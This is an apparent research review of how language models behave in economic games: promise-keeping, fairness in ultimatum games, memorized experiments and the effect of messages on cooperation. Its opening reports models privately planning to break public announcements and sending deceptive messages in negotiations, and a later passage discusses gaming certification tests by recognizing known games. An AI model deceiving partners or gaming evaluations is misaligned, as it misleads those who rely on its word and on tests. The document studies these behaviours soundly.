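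In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90 percent of the deviations were already in the private plan, so the models usually intended to break their word when they gave it. A guilt-averse player who plans to defect has a reason to announce it, because this lowers the others' expectations and so reduces the guilt. A player who dislikes lying also has a reason to be open. The planned deception is therefore evidence that neither guilt aversion nor a dislike of lying strongly influenced the models in this set-up.

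But the set-up may have encouraged deception. The prompt still instructed the models to maximize their outcome. It also had separate questions about what they planned to do and what they would say in public, which suggested that the two answers could differ. When each model made its final choice, its input included both its private plan and its announcement. A model that had planned to deceive could act consistently with only one of them, and it may have followed the plan in reaction to the most recent reasoning in its record.

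Models keep more of their promises in a longer game with room for bargaining. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models and people compete for territory on a map and make unenforced private deals. A mixed group of models kept 70.2 percent of their agreements and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7 percent, compared with 65.4 percent for people. Only Gemini's lead over people was statistically significant. The models' private reasoning also revealed deceptive messages in 20.2 percent of the mixed group's negotiations and 31.2 percent of Gemini's. Keeping a deal can lead to more deals in such a game, so self-interest could explain these rates, as could guilt or a norm of keeping promises.

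Models may break some promises by mistake or because they could never have kept them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) separates promises a model could have kept from those it could not, for instance because it would no longer be running when it was due to act. *From Apology to Action* (2026) includes a case in which Claude proposed that both players cooperate and then defected while its partner cooperated. In another case, Claude described both players choosing Option A as cooperation, although A meant defecting. Researchers who count broken promises should therefore also check whether the model correctly identified the option it promised to take.

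## Fairness norms and remembered games

A model that offers half of the money in an ultimatum game may be avoiding unequal outcomes, following a learned rule such as "split evenly", or repeating what people did in experiments described in its training data. It may also be maximizing its own payoff and offering half because a lower offer could be rejected. It is just as hard to tell why a responder turns down 10 points out of 100. It may be avoiding an outcome in which it gets less than the proposer, applying a rule against accepting unfair offers, or reproducing the well-known human tendency to refuse them.

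The ultimatum game is well suited to separating these explanations because the responder moves last and already knows the offer, so she doesn't have to guess what the proposer will do. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) summarizes published results in which people offer around 40 percent on average and often reject offers below 20 percent. Because these results are specific, an experimenter can change the payoffs until the familiar answer is no longer the best one. If rejecting earns 40 points instead of nothing, a responder who weighs outcomes should reject more offers, while one who repeats a remembered threshold should not.

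A fixed rule such as "reject anything below a third" would also stay the same. Changing the payoffs therefore separates calculation from rules and memories. Separating a rule from a memory requires an unfamiliar game, where a norm of fairness could still apply but the model would have no published result to repeat.

### What models offer

Polachek and colleagues had ten models play the ultimatum game and the dictator game. Since a dictator's partner can't refuse the offer, a proposer who gives more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game is probably guarding against rejection. The stakes ran from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and the researchers asked each model 150 times in each condition.

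Five models generally gave more when the other player could reject the offer: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.1. (The study's list of model identifiers suggests that two of these were actually GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.) The other five mostly gave less. GPT-4 gave away nearly half of the money in the dictator game but offered only 17 to 32 percent in the ultimatum game, which a stable preference for equality can't explain.

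Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to see the strategic difference between the games, but GPT-4 may simply have followed the longer argument for giving the minimum in the ultimatum game's instructions. Both sets of instructions explained that giving the minimum would earn the model the most, and the ultimatum version also explained why a responder who wants money should accept any offer.

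The researchers took the ultimatum game instructions from an experiment in India, where people who read them offered an average of 19 percent. GPT-5.1 offered 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 37 percent. These offers are closer to the textbook average of 40 percent than to the 19 percent that people offered after reading the same text. The models may be remembering the textbook result, but a fairness norm that the instructions don't change would produce the same offers.

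DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and there the role of memory is visible. The instructions never named the game, but the model recognized it from the rules and recalled that proposers tend to offer 30 to 40 percent and that responders often reject offers below 20 percent. In one run with 20 rupees at stake, it settled on an offer of 5. It used the published results to forecast what the responder would accept, then looked for a cheap offer that seemed safe. Remembering an experiment is therefore compatible with calculating, since even a selfish proposer needs some forecast of this kind. (DeepSeek-R1's most common offer was a single rupee.)

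Repeating an instruction also changed the models' offers. The instructions began by asking the model to respond as if it were human, and a second version repeated this request near the end. The researchers estimated that the repetition raised offers by 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 15 for GPT-4. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's offers, which were then exactly 30 percent in all 1,500 runs.

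Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, varied who was playing as well as the stakes, which ran from $10 to $10,000. Each of six models either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. The researchers also asked each model, in the responder's role, for the lowest share it would accept:

| Model | Average share offered | Average lowest acceptable share |
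|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

Offers varied widely between situations, which the averages don't show. With $10 at stake and another AI as the responder, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92 percent when it played for itself but recommended offering only about 20 percent when it advised a person. As the stakes rose, four of the models offered smaller shares, Gemma offered larger ones, and GPT-5 mini hardly changed. A player who wants only money has no reason to change the share with the stakes, unless it expects responders to be less willing to reject offers when more money is at stake.

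Araujo and Uhlig concluded that copying the experimental literature plays little or no part in the models' offers. They base this on the models' written explanations, but warn that these don't reliably show how a model reached its offer. The amounts offered are better evidence, because people most often offer half, and a model that copied them would not offer 62 or 92 percent.

Offers that large need not come from generosity either, since many of the explanations treat rejection as the main danger and a bigger offer as the way to avoid it. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and offer an AI $9 to make acceptance more likely. A proposer who wanted to earn the most would offer far less.

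### Which offers models reject

A model that states a minimum acceptable offer may not apply it when an offer arrives. Polachek and colleagues didn't test responders. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* reports actual accept-or-reject choices from GPT-4o in an ultimatum game with 100 points. The proposer could offer an equal split or one fixed unequal split, and each player got 10 points if the responder rejected.

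GPT-4o accepted every unequal offer between 25 and 40 points. It rejected 4 percent of offers of 20 points and 46 percent of offers of 15. Among the 112 people in the comparison experiment, the rejection rate rose more gradually, from 4 percent for offers of 40 points to 19 percent for offers of 15.

GPT-4o's sharp change comes at offers just below 20 percent, as the published experiments would suggest, but a dislike of getting less than the other player could produce a change at the same point. A responder who rejects 15 points loses 5 and closes a gap of 70, so rejecting is worthwhile for anyone who minds each point of the gap more than one fourteenth as much as losing a point. A responder who rejects 20 points loses 10 and closes a gap of 60, which requires a weight above one sixth. A responder with a weight of one tenth would therefore reject 15 and accept 20. Responders always received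 10 points for rejecting, so the results can't show whether the threshold would have moved with that payoff.

### Paying responders to reject

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, with a set of five experiments called SILICA. In the ordinary version of its ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing, but in an altered version she gets 40 points.

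A model that has learned that people reject offers below about a third of the total will reject an offer of 20 in the altered game, but so will a model that simply compares the offer with the 40 it would get by rejecting. Both will accept 45. Only offers between 30 and 40 distinguish the two, because the first model accepts 37 and the second rejects it.

In the original design, each responder received offers from a copy of the same model, and seven of the nine models never received an offer in this range. Bin Tareaf therefore added a fixed schedule in which every responder received offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points in both versions of the game.

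Of the twelve models, only R1-Distill set its threshold for accepting offers where the payoffs required. It was also the only one trained to work through problems before answering. In the altered game, it rejected offers from 10 to 37 more than 95 percent of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above.

The others failed in different ways:

- Two models moved their threshold in the right direction, Qwen3-14B from 25 to 33 and Qwen2.5-7B from 33 to 40. Bin Tareaf counts both as falling short, although accepting and rejecting pay the same at 40.
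- Two moved it the wrong way. Qwen2.5-14B went from 33 down to 10, and Mistral from 50 to 45.
- Three had no clear threshold in the altered game. One of them, Qwen3-8B, accepted everything in both versions, even 10 points when it could have had a guaranteed 40.
- Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 rejected nearly every offer in the ordinary game, where accepting always pays more.
- Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game but acquired one in the altered game, where it rejected 30 and accepted 33.

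An overall rejection rate would have been misleading here. Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 would have looked sensitive to the new payoffs just because they rejected almost everything, and Qwen3-8B would have looked as if it were following a script.

Bin Tareaf calls Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorized boundary because its threshold matches the human one. But people show this threshold in the ordinary game, while Qwen3-32B showed it only after the payoffs changed, which is odd if the model had memorized it.

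Concern for the proposer could also produce this threshold. If the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, a responder who accepts 33 instead of rejecting for 40 gives up 7 points and lets the proposer have 67. Suppose she values each of the proposer's points at one eighth of her own. Accepting 30 is then worth 30 + 70/8 = 38.75 to her, so she rejects it. Accepting 33 is worth 33 + 67/8, or about 41.4, so she accepts. Raising the payoff for rejection to 50 would help distinguish the explanations. A memorized threshold would stay near a third, this responder's threshold would rise to about 43, and the threshold of a responder who cares only about her own points would rise to 50. "Where the payoffs required" therefore describes what the payoffs require of a responder who cares only about her own points.

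Other results from SILICA depended on the order in which the prompt listed the actions, rather than on payoffs or memory. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Bin Tareaf reversed that order and left every word and payoff unchanged. Cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B, which had cooperated 85 percent of the time, and by 40 points in Llama-3.1. Across the games with enough runs for a statistical test, only 8 of 71 comparisons of this kind showed a significant effect. But an experimenter who had used a single order could not have known that Qwen3-14B's high rate of cooperation depended on it.

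### Remembered games and data leakage

A model's training data may include the results of a famous experiment. Researchers call this data leakage. A model that reproduces the human result may therefore have the relevant preference, or it may only be reproducing descriptions of people who do.

Bin Tareaf recounts a dispute over this problem in the naming game, where players meet in pairs and each proposes a name, trying to match the other's. Groups of people settle on a shared name this way without anyone seeing the whole group. In 2025, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported that populations of language models do too. Barrie and Törnberg objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that models would leave the same record whether they developed a convention or reproduced a memorized experiment, so researchers can't tell from the record which happened.

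Disguising the game helps only if the model doesn't recognize it, and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning shows that a model can identify a game from its rules alone. But recognizing a game doesn't prove that the model used what it remembered. Bin Tareaf asked the models separately whether they could identify each experiment from its instructions, and their answers predicted none of their behavior in the games.

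The better response is to change the game so that the remembered result and the best choice differ, as with the 40-point payment. Bin Tareaf changed the repeated prisoner's dilemma this way, making cooperation more profitable than defection in every round. In the ordinary game, people tend to defect more in the last round, when their partner can no longer retaliate. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds of the altered game but defected in 32 percent of last rounds, although defecting only lost it points. This looks much more like a remembered pattern than a preference.

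The naming game shows how easily an experimenter can mistake other behavior for memory. Six models in SILICA reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the procedure could detect one. In the five with complete records, the players matched in each of the first twenty interactions, although two players choosing at random from ten names would match only one time in ten. Bin Tareaf first concluded that the models were retrieving a known result, but every player had seen the ten names in the same order and had picked the first.

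When each player saw the names in a different order, the same five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree. They still agreed faster than simulated players in the standard model of the game, apparently because copies of a model favor the same names. The instant agreement had come partly from seeing the names in the same order, so it wasn't evidence that the models had memorized the experiment or negotiated.

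These problems also matter to anyone who wants to certify models by having them play games. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose such tests and ask whether a company could cheat by adding software that recognizes well-known games and plays them fairly. They suggest drawing new payoffs and descriptions for every test. They also point out that fair play would be suspicious if it never responded to the payoffs.

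### "Guilt" as a dislike of being ahead

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, GPT-4o invested in 97 percent of trust games and returned money in 95 percent, compared with 44 and 33 percent for people. GPT-4o's rates hardly changed when the researchers varied the payoffs.

The researchers summarized these choices with a utility function. Leaving out a term for moral reasoning, it is

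utility = own points − α × (points behind the other player) − β × (points ahead of the other player)

The paper calls α "envy" and β "guilt". Here "guilt" means a dislike of being ahead, not guilt aversion. The paper estimates β at 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people.

In the promise game, a trustee who defects ends up $14 ahead of the trustor, whatever the trustor expected. With β = 0.61, defecting is worth 14 − (0.61 × 14) = 5.46 to him, which is less than the 10 he gets by cooperating, so he cooperates. With β = 0.24, defecting is worth 10.64, so he defects.

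GPT-4o's high β may not reflect a dislike of being ahead either. The researchers describe their estimates as a summary of behavior and suggest that GPT-4o may follow a fixed rule of cooperating whenever it can. The payoffs they used couldn't rule this out. In the most tempting case, a player whose partner had cooperated could take 90 points and leave the partner with 10, or cooperate for 45 points each. A player with β above 45/80, or about 0.56, cooperates even then, so a β of 0.61 and a rule of always returning cooperation predict the same choice at every set of payoffs in the experiment. If the payoff for defecting rose from 90 to 120 points, a player with β = 0.61 would defect, while one following the rule would still cooperate.

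The estimate of envy (α) is less certain than the estimate of guilt (β). The January 2026 paper gives an α of 0.04, a quarter of the human value of 0.16. Chen and colleagues, three of whom worked on the study, cite its 2025 version and give 0.18, slightly above the human value. They give a β of 0.67, and in both sources β is well over twice the human value.

### Training a preference into a model

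The researchers then tried to give GPT-4o a definite preference through fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples. Describing a preference in the prompt had not worked, since GPT-4o kept cooperating at high rates even when told to be self-interested. They wrote 400 worked solutions to sequential prisoner's dilemmas for each of two versions. The "rational" version learned to maximize its own points, while the "moral" version learned to give equal weight to its own points and to what it would earn if everyone acted as it did.

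In the game used for training, the rational version changed as intended. GPT-4o had returned its partner's cooperation 98 percent of the time, and the rational version never did. The moral version still did so in 89 percent of cases. The ultimatum game, which was not part of the training, shows how far the new preferences carried over. The table gives the share of unequal offers that each responder rejected:

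| Points offered out of 100 | People | GPT-4o | Rational version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 35 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| 30 | 4% | 0% | 4% | 34% |
| 25 | 10% | 0% | 76% | 40% |
| 20 | 12% | 4% | 86% | 74% |
| 15 | 19% | 46% | 100% | 98% |

A responder who wants only points should accept all of these offers, because rejecting one earns only 10. The rational version rejected most offers of 25 or less. Before the training, GPT-4o had nearly always accepted such offers, except at 15. The researchers describe the rational version's acceptance rate as consistent with its beliefs about the other player, but a responder who already has an offer doesn't need those beliefs to compare it with the 10 points for rejecting. The moral version should also have accepted every offer, according to the paper's account of that preference.

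The estimates of β also fell only part of the way to zero, reaching 0.22 for the rational version and 0.44 for the moral one, although both sets of examples came from players with a β of zero. The researchers acknowledge some of these inconsistencies and attribute them to the small, narrow set of examples. Training on one game changed how the model played others but did not give it the intended preference. A model that learned promise-keeping or guilt aversion from one kind of game might likewise fail to carry it over to others.

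### Reasoning models and cooperation

GPT-4o answers without a separate stage of reasoning. The researchers gave the same games to two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, without fine-tuning them. Both almost never cooperated, invested, returned money or proposed an equal split, and they expected little cooperation from others. They did accept ultimatum offers, as a player who wants only points should. They came closer to the intended "rational" player than the version of GPT-4o trained for that role. DeepSeek-R1 behaved similarly in the dictator game, where it almost always gave nothing.

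Telling a model to reason can have the same effect. Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round of SILICA's ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but when Bin Tareaf told it to think step by step before answering, its cooperation rate fell by 99 percentage points.

Still, reasoning training doesn't always make a model selfish. R1-Distill cooperated in 73 percent of rounds in the same game, even though it responded best of the models to the payoffs in the ultimatum game. Models can also free-ride without reasoning training, leaving others to provide something that benefits everyone. With its optional reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B contributed 15 percent of its points in the first round of SILICA's public goods game and nothing in the last. The smaller Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B contributed everything throughout. R1-Distill completed only one run of that game, too few to show whether its reasoning training made it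 contribute less.

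## How messages and past moves affect repeated games

In later rounds of a repeated game, a model reads a record of its own and its partner's past moves. Each one can influence the model's next move in three ways. It gives the model a reason to reciprocate, it is evidence about what the partner expects, and it is text that the model may imitate.

Suppose a language model and a partner play three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both know that the third round is the last. Both cooperate in the first two rounds, and the model cooperates again in the third. It may be repaying its partner's cooperation. It may have inferred that a partner who has cooperated twice is counting on the 3 points for mutual cooperation and be trying not to disappoint her. Or it may be continuing a pattern in the prompt, which already contains "You chose to cooperate" twice.

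A message before the last round could separate these motives. If the partner writes, "I'll cooperate again, but I expect you to defect now," a player who repays past kindness still cooperates, but a guilt-averse player can defect without disappointing her much. (With γ = 1 and a partner who is sure to cooperate, he gives up the extra 2 points only if b is above two thirds.) If the partner instead defected in round 2 and then writes, "I'll cooperate this time, and I'm counting on you to do the same," a player who repays the last move defects, while a guilt-averse player who believes the message cooperates. A player who repeats his own last move cooperates in both cases. The experiments below varied messages, past moves and partners, but none varied what the partner said she expected.

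### One defection and an alternating partner

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play 1,224 two-player games of ten rounds each, without messages. The models were GPT-4, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. They are old because the journal received the paper in December 2023.

In one ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing. Against a program that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in every round and earned 80 points. Against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 defected in every round after the first and earned 90.

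A player who wanted only points would have defected against both programs, so GPT-4 was reacting to the first defection. The nine cooperative moves that followed had no effect on it. This looks more like the textbook strategy of defecting for good after the first betrayal, which GPT-4 may have learned as a rule, than like repaying each move in kind. But when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again, as people do when experimenters tell them the same thing.

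GPT-4 adjusted even less in a game where both players want to match but prefer different options. A match on GPT-4's favorite gave it 10 points and its partner 7, a match on the partner's favorite gave the reverse, and a mismatch gave both nothing. The partner was a program that alternated between the two options, because people often take turns in this game. GPT-4 chose its own favorite every time, so it matched the program in half the rounds and earned 50 points, although alternating would have earned it 85.

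GPT-4 could detect the pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's next move, it was right from the fifth round on. When they asked it to predict before choosing, it also began to alternate from the fifth round. In a further experiment with 195 people, GPT-4 matched its human partners' choices more often when it was asked to predict first. Without that request, it could have formed a correct first-order belief about what its partner would do, but it didn't act on one. A model that plays this way would probably ignore its partner's expectations too, unless the prompt brought them up.

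### How messages made play steadier

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran 19,200 ten-round games, each between two copies of the same model. They tested four small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In half of the games, each player wrote one short sentence before every choice, and the program revealed both at the same time. The players were not told how many rounds there would be.

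The players always chose between A and B, and the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, arranged to make four different games. In the prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift, A means cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, both players do best if both choose A, but a player who chooses A gets 0 if the partner chooses B. In Harmony, A gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. The prompt presented each game in one of six settings: neutral, business, environmental policy, friendship, a team at work or international relations.

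Lorè and colleagues measured how often players changed their action from one round to the next. On average, players switched 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. Out of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, messages significantly reduced switching in 71 and increased it in five, all of them in the friendship or team setting. The table gives averages calculated from the published results for each game:

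| Model | Switching in all games, no messages | Switching in all games, messages | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma, no messages | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% | 44% | 91% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% | 48% | 76% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% | 70% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% | 72% | 82% |

Most of the overall reduction comes from Qwen and Granite. Without messages, more than 90 percent of Qwen players and more than 80 percent of Granite players changed their action after every round, whereas a player choosing at random would switch at most half the time. They did this even in Harmony, where choosing B always loses points. When both players alternated in Harmony, they usually did so in step, both choosing A and then both choosing B.

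Reciprocity can't produce this pattern. Two players who copy each other's last move will keep choosing the same action if they start with the same one, and will swap actions every round if they start with different ones. Lorè and colleagues point out that the data would fit a model that tends not to repeat its own last action. That would be transcript conditioning, but they can't confirm it because they didn't vary how the prompt presented earlier rounds.

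Messages can make play more stable without increasing cooperation. Suppose ten players alternate between cooperating and defecting. If messages led five of them to cooperate every time and the other five to defect every time, switching would fall from 100 percent to zero, but the cooperation rate would stay at 50 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players did mostly settle on cooperation. Both cooperated in 72 percent of rounds with messages and 42 percent without. However, the cooperative option was always called A and always came first in the instructions, and Bin Tareaf found that order alone can change cooperation rates considerably.

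The experiment is a weak test of promises. As in the announcement games of Shi and colleagues, the prompt told players to get the highest possible score. It also told players who could send messages not to reveal their planned actions, and warned them that messages weren't binding. The prompts for games without messages left out the advice about messages, which may account for part of the difference between the two kinds of game.

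### Replacing the last message

To find out what it was about the messages that mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed 38,400 decisions from the games with messages. They kept the record of earlier rounds, including earlier messages, and replaced only the text just before the choice. They then read off the probability that the model gave to A. If this probability is p in one round and r in the next, the chance that the two choices differ is

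p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = (r − p)² + p(1 − p) + r(1 − r)

The first term on the right measures how far the model's preference moved between rounds, and the other two measure how undecided it was in each round. A model that goes from a 90 percent chance of choosing A to a 10 percent chance switches with probability 0.82, mostly because its preference has moved. A model that stays at 50 percent switches with probability 0.5, entirely because it is undecided.

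The researchers compared seven versions of the text. For dummy text, they used "The sky is blue. Grass is green. Seven is odd. Squares have four sides." The table shows by how many percentage points each version reduced expected switching compared with no message, so a negative number means less stable play:

| Text just before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message, labeled as the partner's | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
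| Model's own message, labeled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, labeled as the model's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Model's own message, labeled as its own | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Dummy text, labeled as unrelated | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Dummy text, labeled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |
| No message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen responded much more to who the prompt said had written a message than to who had actually written it. Messages from either player reduced expected switching by about 13 points when the prompt attributed them to the partner, but by less than 5 when it attributed them to Qwen itself. It is less surprising that the real author made no difference, since both players ran on the same model and probably wrote similar things.

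Unrelated text also steadied Qwen's and Falcon's choices. The remarks about the sky and grass, which were labeled as unrelated, steadied Qwen more than half as much as a real message from its partner did, and steadied Falcon slightly more than a real message did. Nearly all of the remarks' effect on Qwen came from Qwen being less undecided. The partner's real message also made Qwen less undecided, but it reduced the movement in Qwen's preference between rounds by about 4 points, compared with 1 point for the remarks.

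The partner's latest message had almost no effect on Gemma or Granite, although messages had cut Granite's switching by more than 70 points over whole games. Earlier messages and the steadier play that followed them may explain the difference, since the replay kept both in the record.

In all four models, the dummy text made play less stable when the prompt attributed it to the partner. A partner who replies "Grass is green" when the players need to coordinate may seem uncooperative or broken, so this text isn't a neutral control. A useful placebo message would have to sound like something a sensible partner might write, without revealing what that partner expects.

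### Combining a message with a past move

In a second replay, the prompt stated that the model had just chosen A and that its partner had chosen either A or B. In a new message, the partner then said it intended either to pursue "the mutually beneficial outcome" or to prioritize its own score. A model that ignored the partner's last move would react to these messages the same way whether the partner had chosen A or B.

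The effect of a partner's message depended on her last move. Replacing the mutual-benefit message with the selfish one raised Gemma's expected switching by 12 points if the partner had just chosen A, but lowered it by 24 points if she had chosen B. Granite's rose by 20 points after A and fell by 13 after B, and Qwen's rose by 3 and fell by 4. Falcon's rose by 40 points after A and hardly changed after B. Perhaps the models switch less when a partner's message fits her last move, although Lorè and colleagues don't assume that either message fits A or B in every game.

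All four models therefore combined the message with the record of past moves. Both messages said what the partner intended to do, not what she expected of the model. The results also measure switching rather than cooperation, so they don't show which message led to more cooperation.

The researchers then looked for the effect of messages inside Qwen and Falcon. These models process text in 28 layers, each producing a long list of numbers called activations. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers averaged the activations after each of the two messages, with each past move appearing equally often. They scaled the difference between the two averages to length one to get a direction, d. In new ten-round games, they removed this direction by replacing the activations h with h − (h · d)d whenever the models chose an action, but not while the models were writing messages.

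Removing the direction significantly increased switching in layers 20, 22 and 24 of both models, but not in any tested layer up to the 18th. Removing it in Qwen's layer 22 raised switching from 6 to 70 percent, not far below Qwen's 85 percent in the prisoner's dilemma without messages. Qwen still made each choice with confidence, so it was alternating rather than choosing at random. Falcon's switching rose by up to 58 percentage points.

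Stable play in these two models evidently depends on something in their later layers that differs between the two messages, but that difference may not concern the partner. The messages also favor different actions, so the direction may simply represent action A as opposed to action B. Lorè and colleagues did not remove a random direction for comparison, so removing any direction of that kind might have disrupted play.

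### Messages that name an action

A single word can be enough to bring about cooperation when the main difficulty is coordination. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had language models play a four-player Stag Hunt. Each player gets 10 points if all four hunt the stag. Otherwise, stag hunters get nothing and hare hunters get 3 points each. Groups made up of Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 never cooperated without messages, but their cooperation rate was 96.7 percent when each player could first broadcast one word. In groups made up of two pairs, with each pair from one model family, the rate rose from 52.2 to 100 percent.

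In cooperative rounds, 73 percent of the messages were the word "stag". A player who wants only points should hunt the stag if there is more than a 30 percent chance that all three others will. These messages make that easy to believe, so players could cooperate without any concern for the others. Transcript conditioning would also explain the result, because "stag" is part of the option's name, "Hunt Stag". Words such as "together" and "cooperate" worked less well, which could be because they are vaguer signals or because they don't repeat the option's name. Madmoun and Lahlou can't tell which difference mattered, since they had no placebo condition.

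Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay one token to take three from another player. With contributions multiplied by 1.6, messages raised the contribution rate from 48 to 71 percent but cut the average payoff from 184 to 128 tokens. Higher contributions should have raised payoffs, so punishment must have cost the players much more than it did without messages. Madmoun and Lahlou think that players who signaled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Messages may also have led players to expect more of each other and to punish those who fell short.

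With a multiplier of 4, messages raised the contribution rate from 55 to 100 percent. In a further test with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, they raised it from zero to 100 percent. But with four players and a multiplier of 4, contributors got back exactly one token for each token they put in, so they lost nothing by contributing.

Written lessons from past play also had a large effect. Before the public goods game, some groups played three simpler games. After each one, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short strategic lesson, often recommending early defection, and the program added it to later prompts. These players averaged 154 tokens in the public goods game, while players with no earlier games averaged 212. When the researchers replaced the lessons with generic advice such as "Consider your options carefully", the average was 251. The groups with lessons and those with generic advice played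 the same sequence of games, so the difference between them came from the text added to the prompts.

### Adapting to partners or keeping a fixed pattern

Models that react to messages may still fail to adjust to what their partners do. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a six-player game in which each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes at least 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, they lose everything with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units, but when p is below one half, the group does better on average by contributing nothing.

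In groups of six copies of the same model, four of the five models tested contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of the games at a risk of 90 percent and in none at 10 percent. When asked separately, three of the models mostly identified the risks at which contributing was worthwhile, but they still contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk.

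The table shows average contributions in four situations where contributing nothing earns a player the most. In the last two, a single model played with five scripted partners:

| Model | Zero risk | Zero risk, prompt says only own payoff matters | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
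| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

When the risk is zero, contributing can't raise anyone's payoff, so a player can't be contributing to save partners from losing money they expected. A norm of paying one's share is a better explanation. Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 largely stopped following that norm once the prompt stated that only the player's own payoff mattered.

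The models responded to their partners, but crudely. In every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions, while the level of risk explained at most 5 percent. Claude gave more when its partners were generous, as reciprocity would predict. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave less, as a player would to save money when others were paying. Qwen3 gave most to partners who gave nothing. Huynh and colleagues found that the models played perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best choice was the usual share of 20 units.

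Qwen3 and Grok also contributed between 8 and 16 units after the outcome was certain, which no belief about their partners could justify. Some of these contributions may be arithmetic mistakes, because the prompt didn't show the running total.

Qwen3's play in the last round is hard to reconcile with guilt aversion. When a group needed only one more round of equal shares to reach the target, Qwen3 contributed nothing in 92 percent of cases. By then its partners had good reason to count on its 2 units, and withholding them put everyone's savings at risk. Even a selfish player who expects the others to contribute should give up 2 units to protect the remaining 20 if the risk of losing them is above about 9 percent. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but when Qwen3 replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

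*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working paper by Teo (2026), argues that models retrieve one level of strategic reasoning for a type of game and keep to it throughout. Teo had Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters play a ten-round public goods game with four players. Average contributions rose slightly at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, whereas people in the comparison data reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens per round.

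Yet when Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model how much the others would contribute, it contributed 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from them, depending on temperature. The increase is similar, 0.5 to 0.7 tokens, for people who match others' contributions. It was smaller for the other models, at 0.25 to 0.34 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and at most 0.23 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Teo concludes that models can respond to their partners but don't update their response during play.

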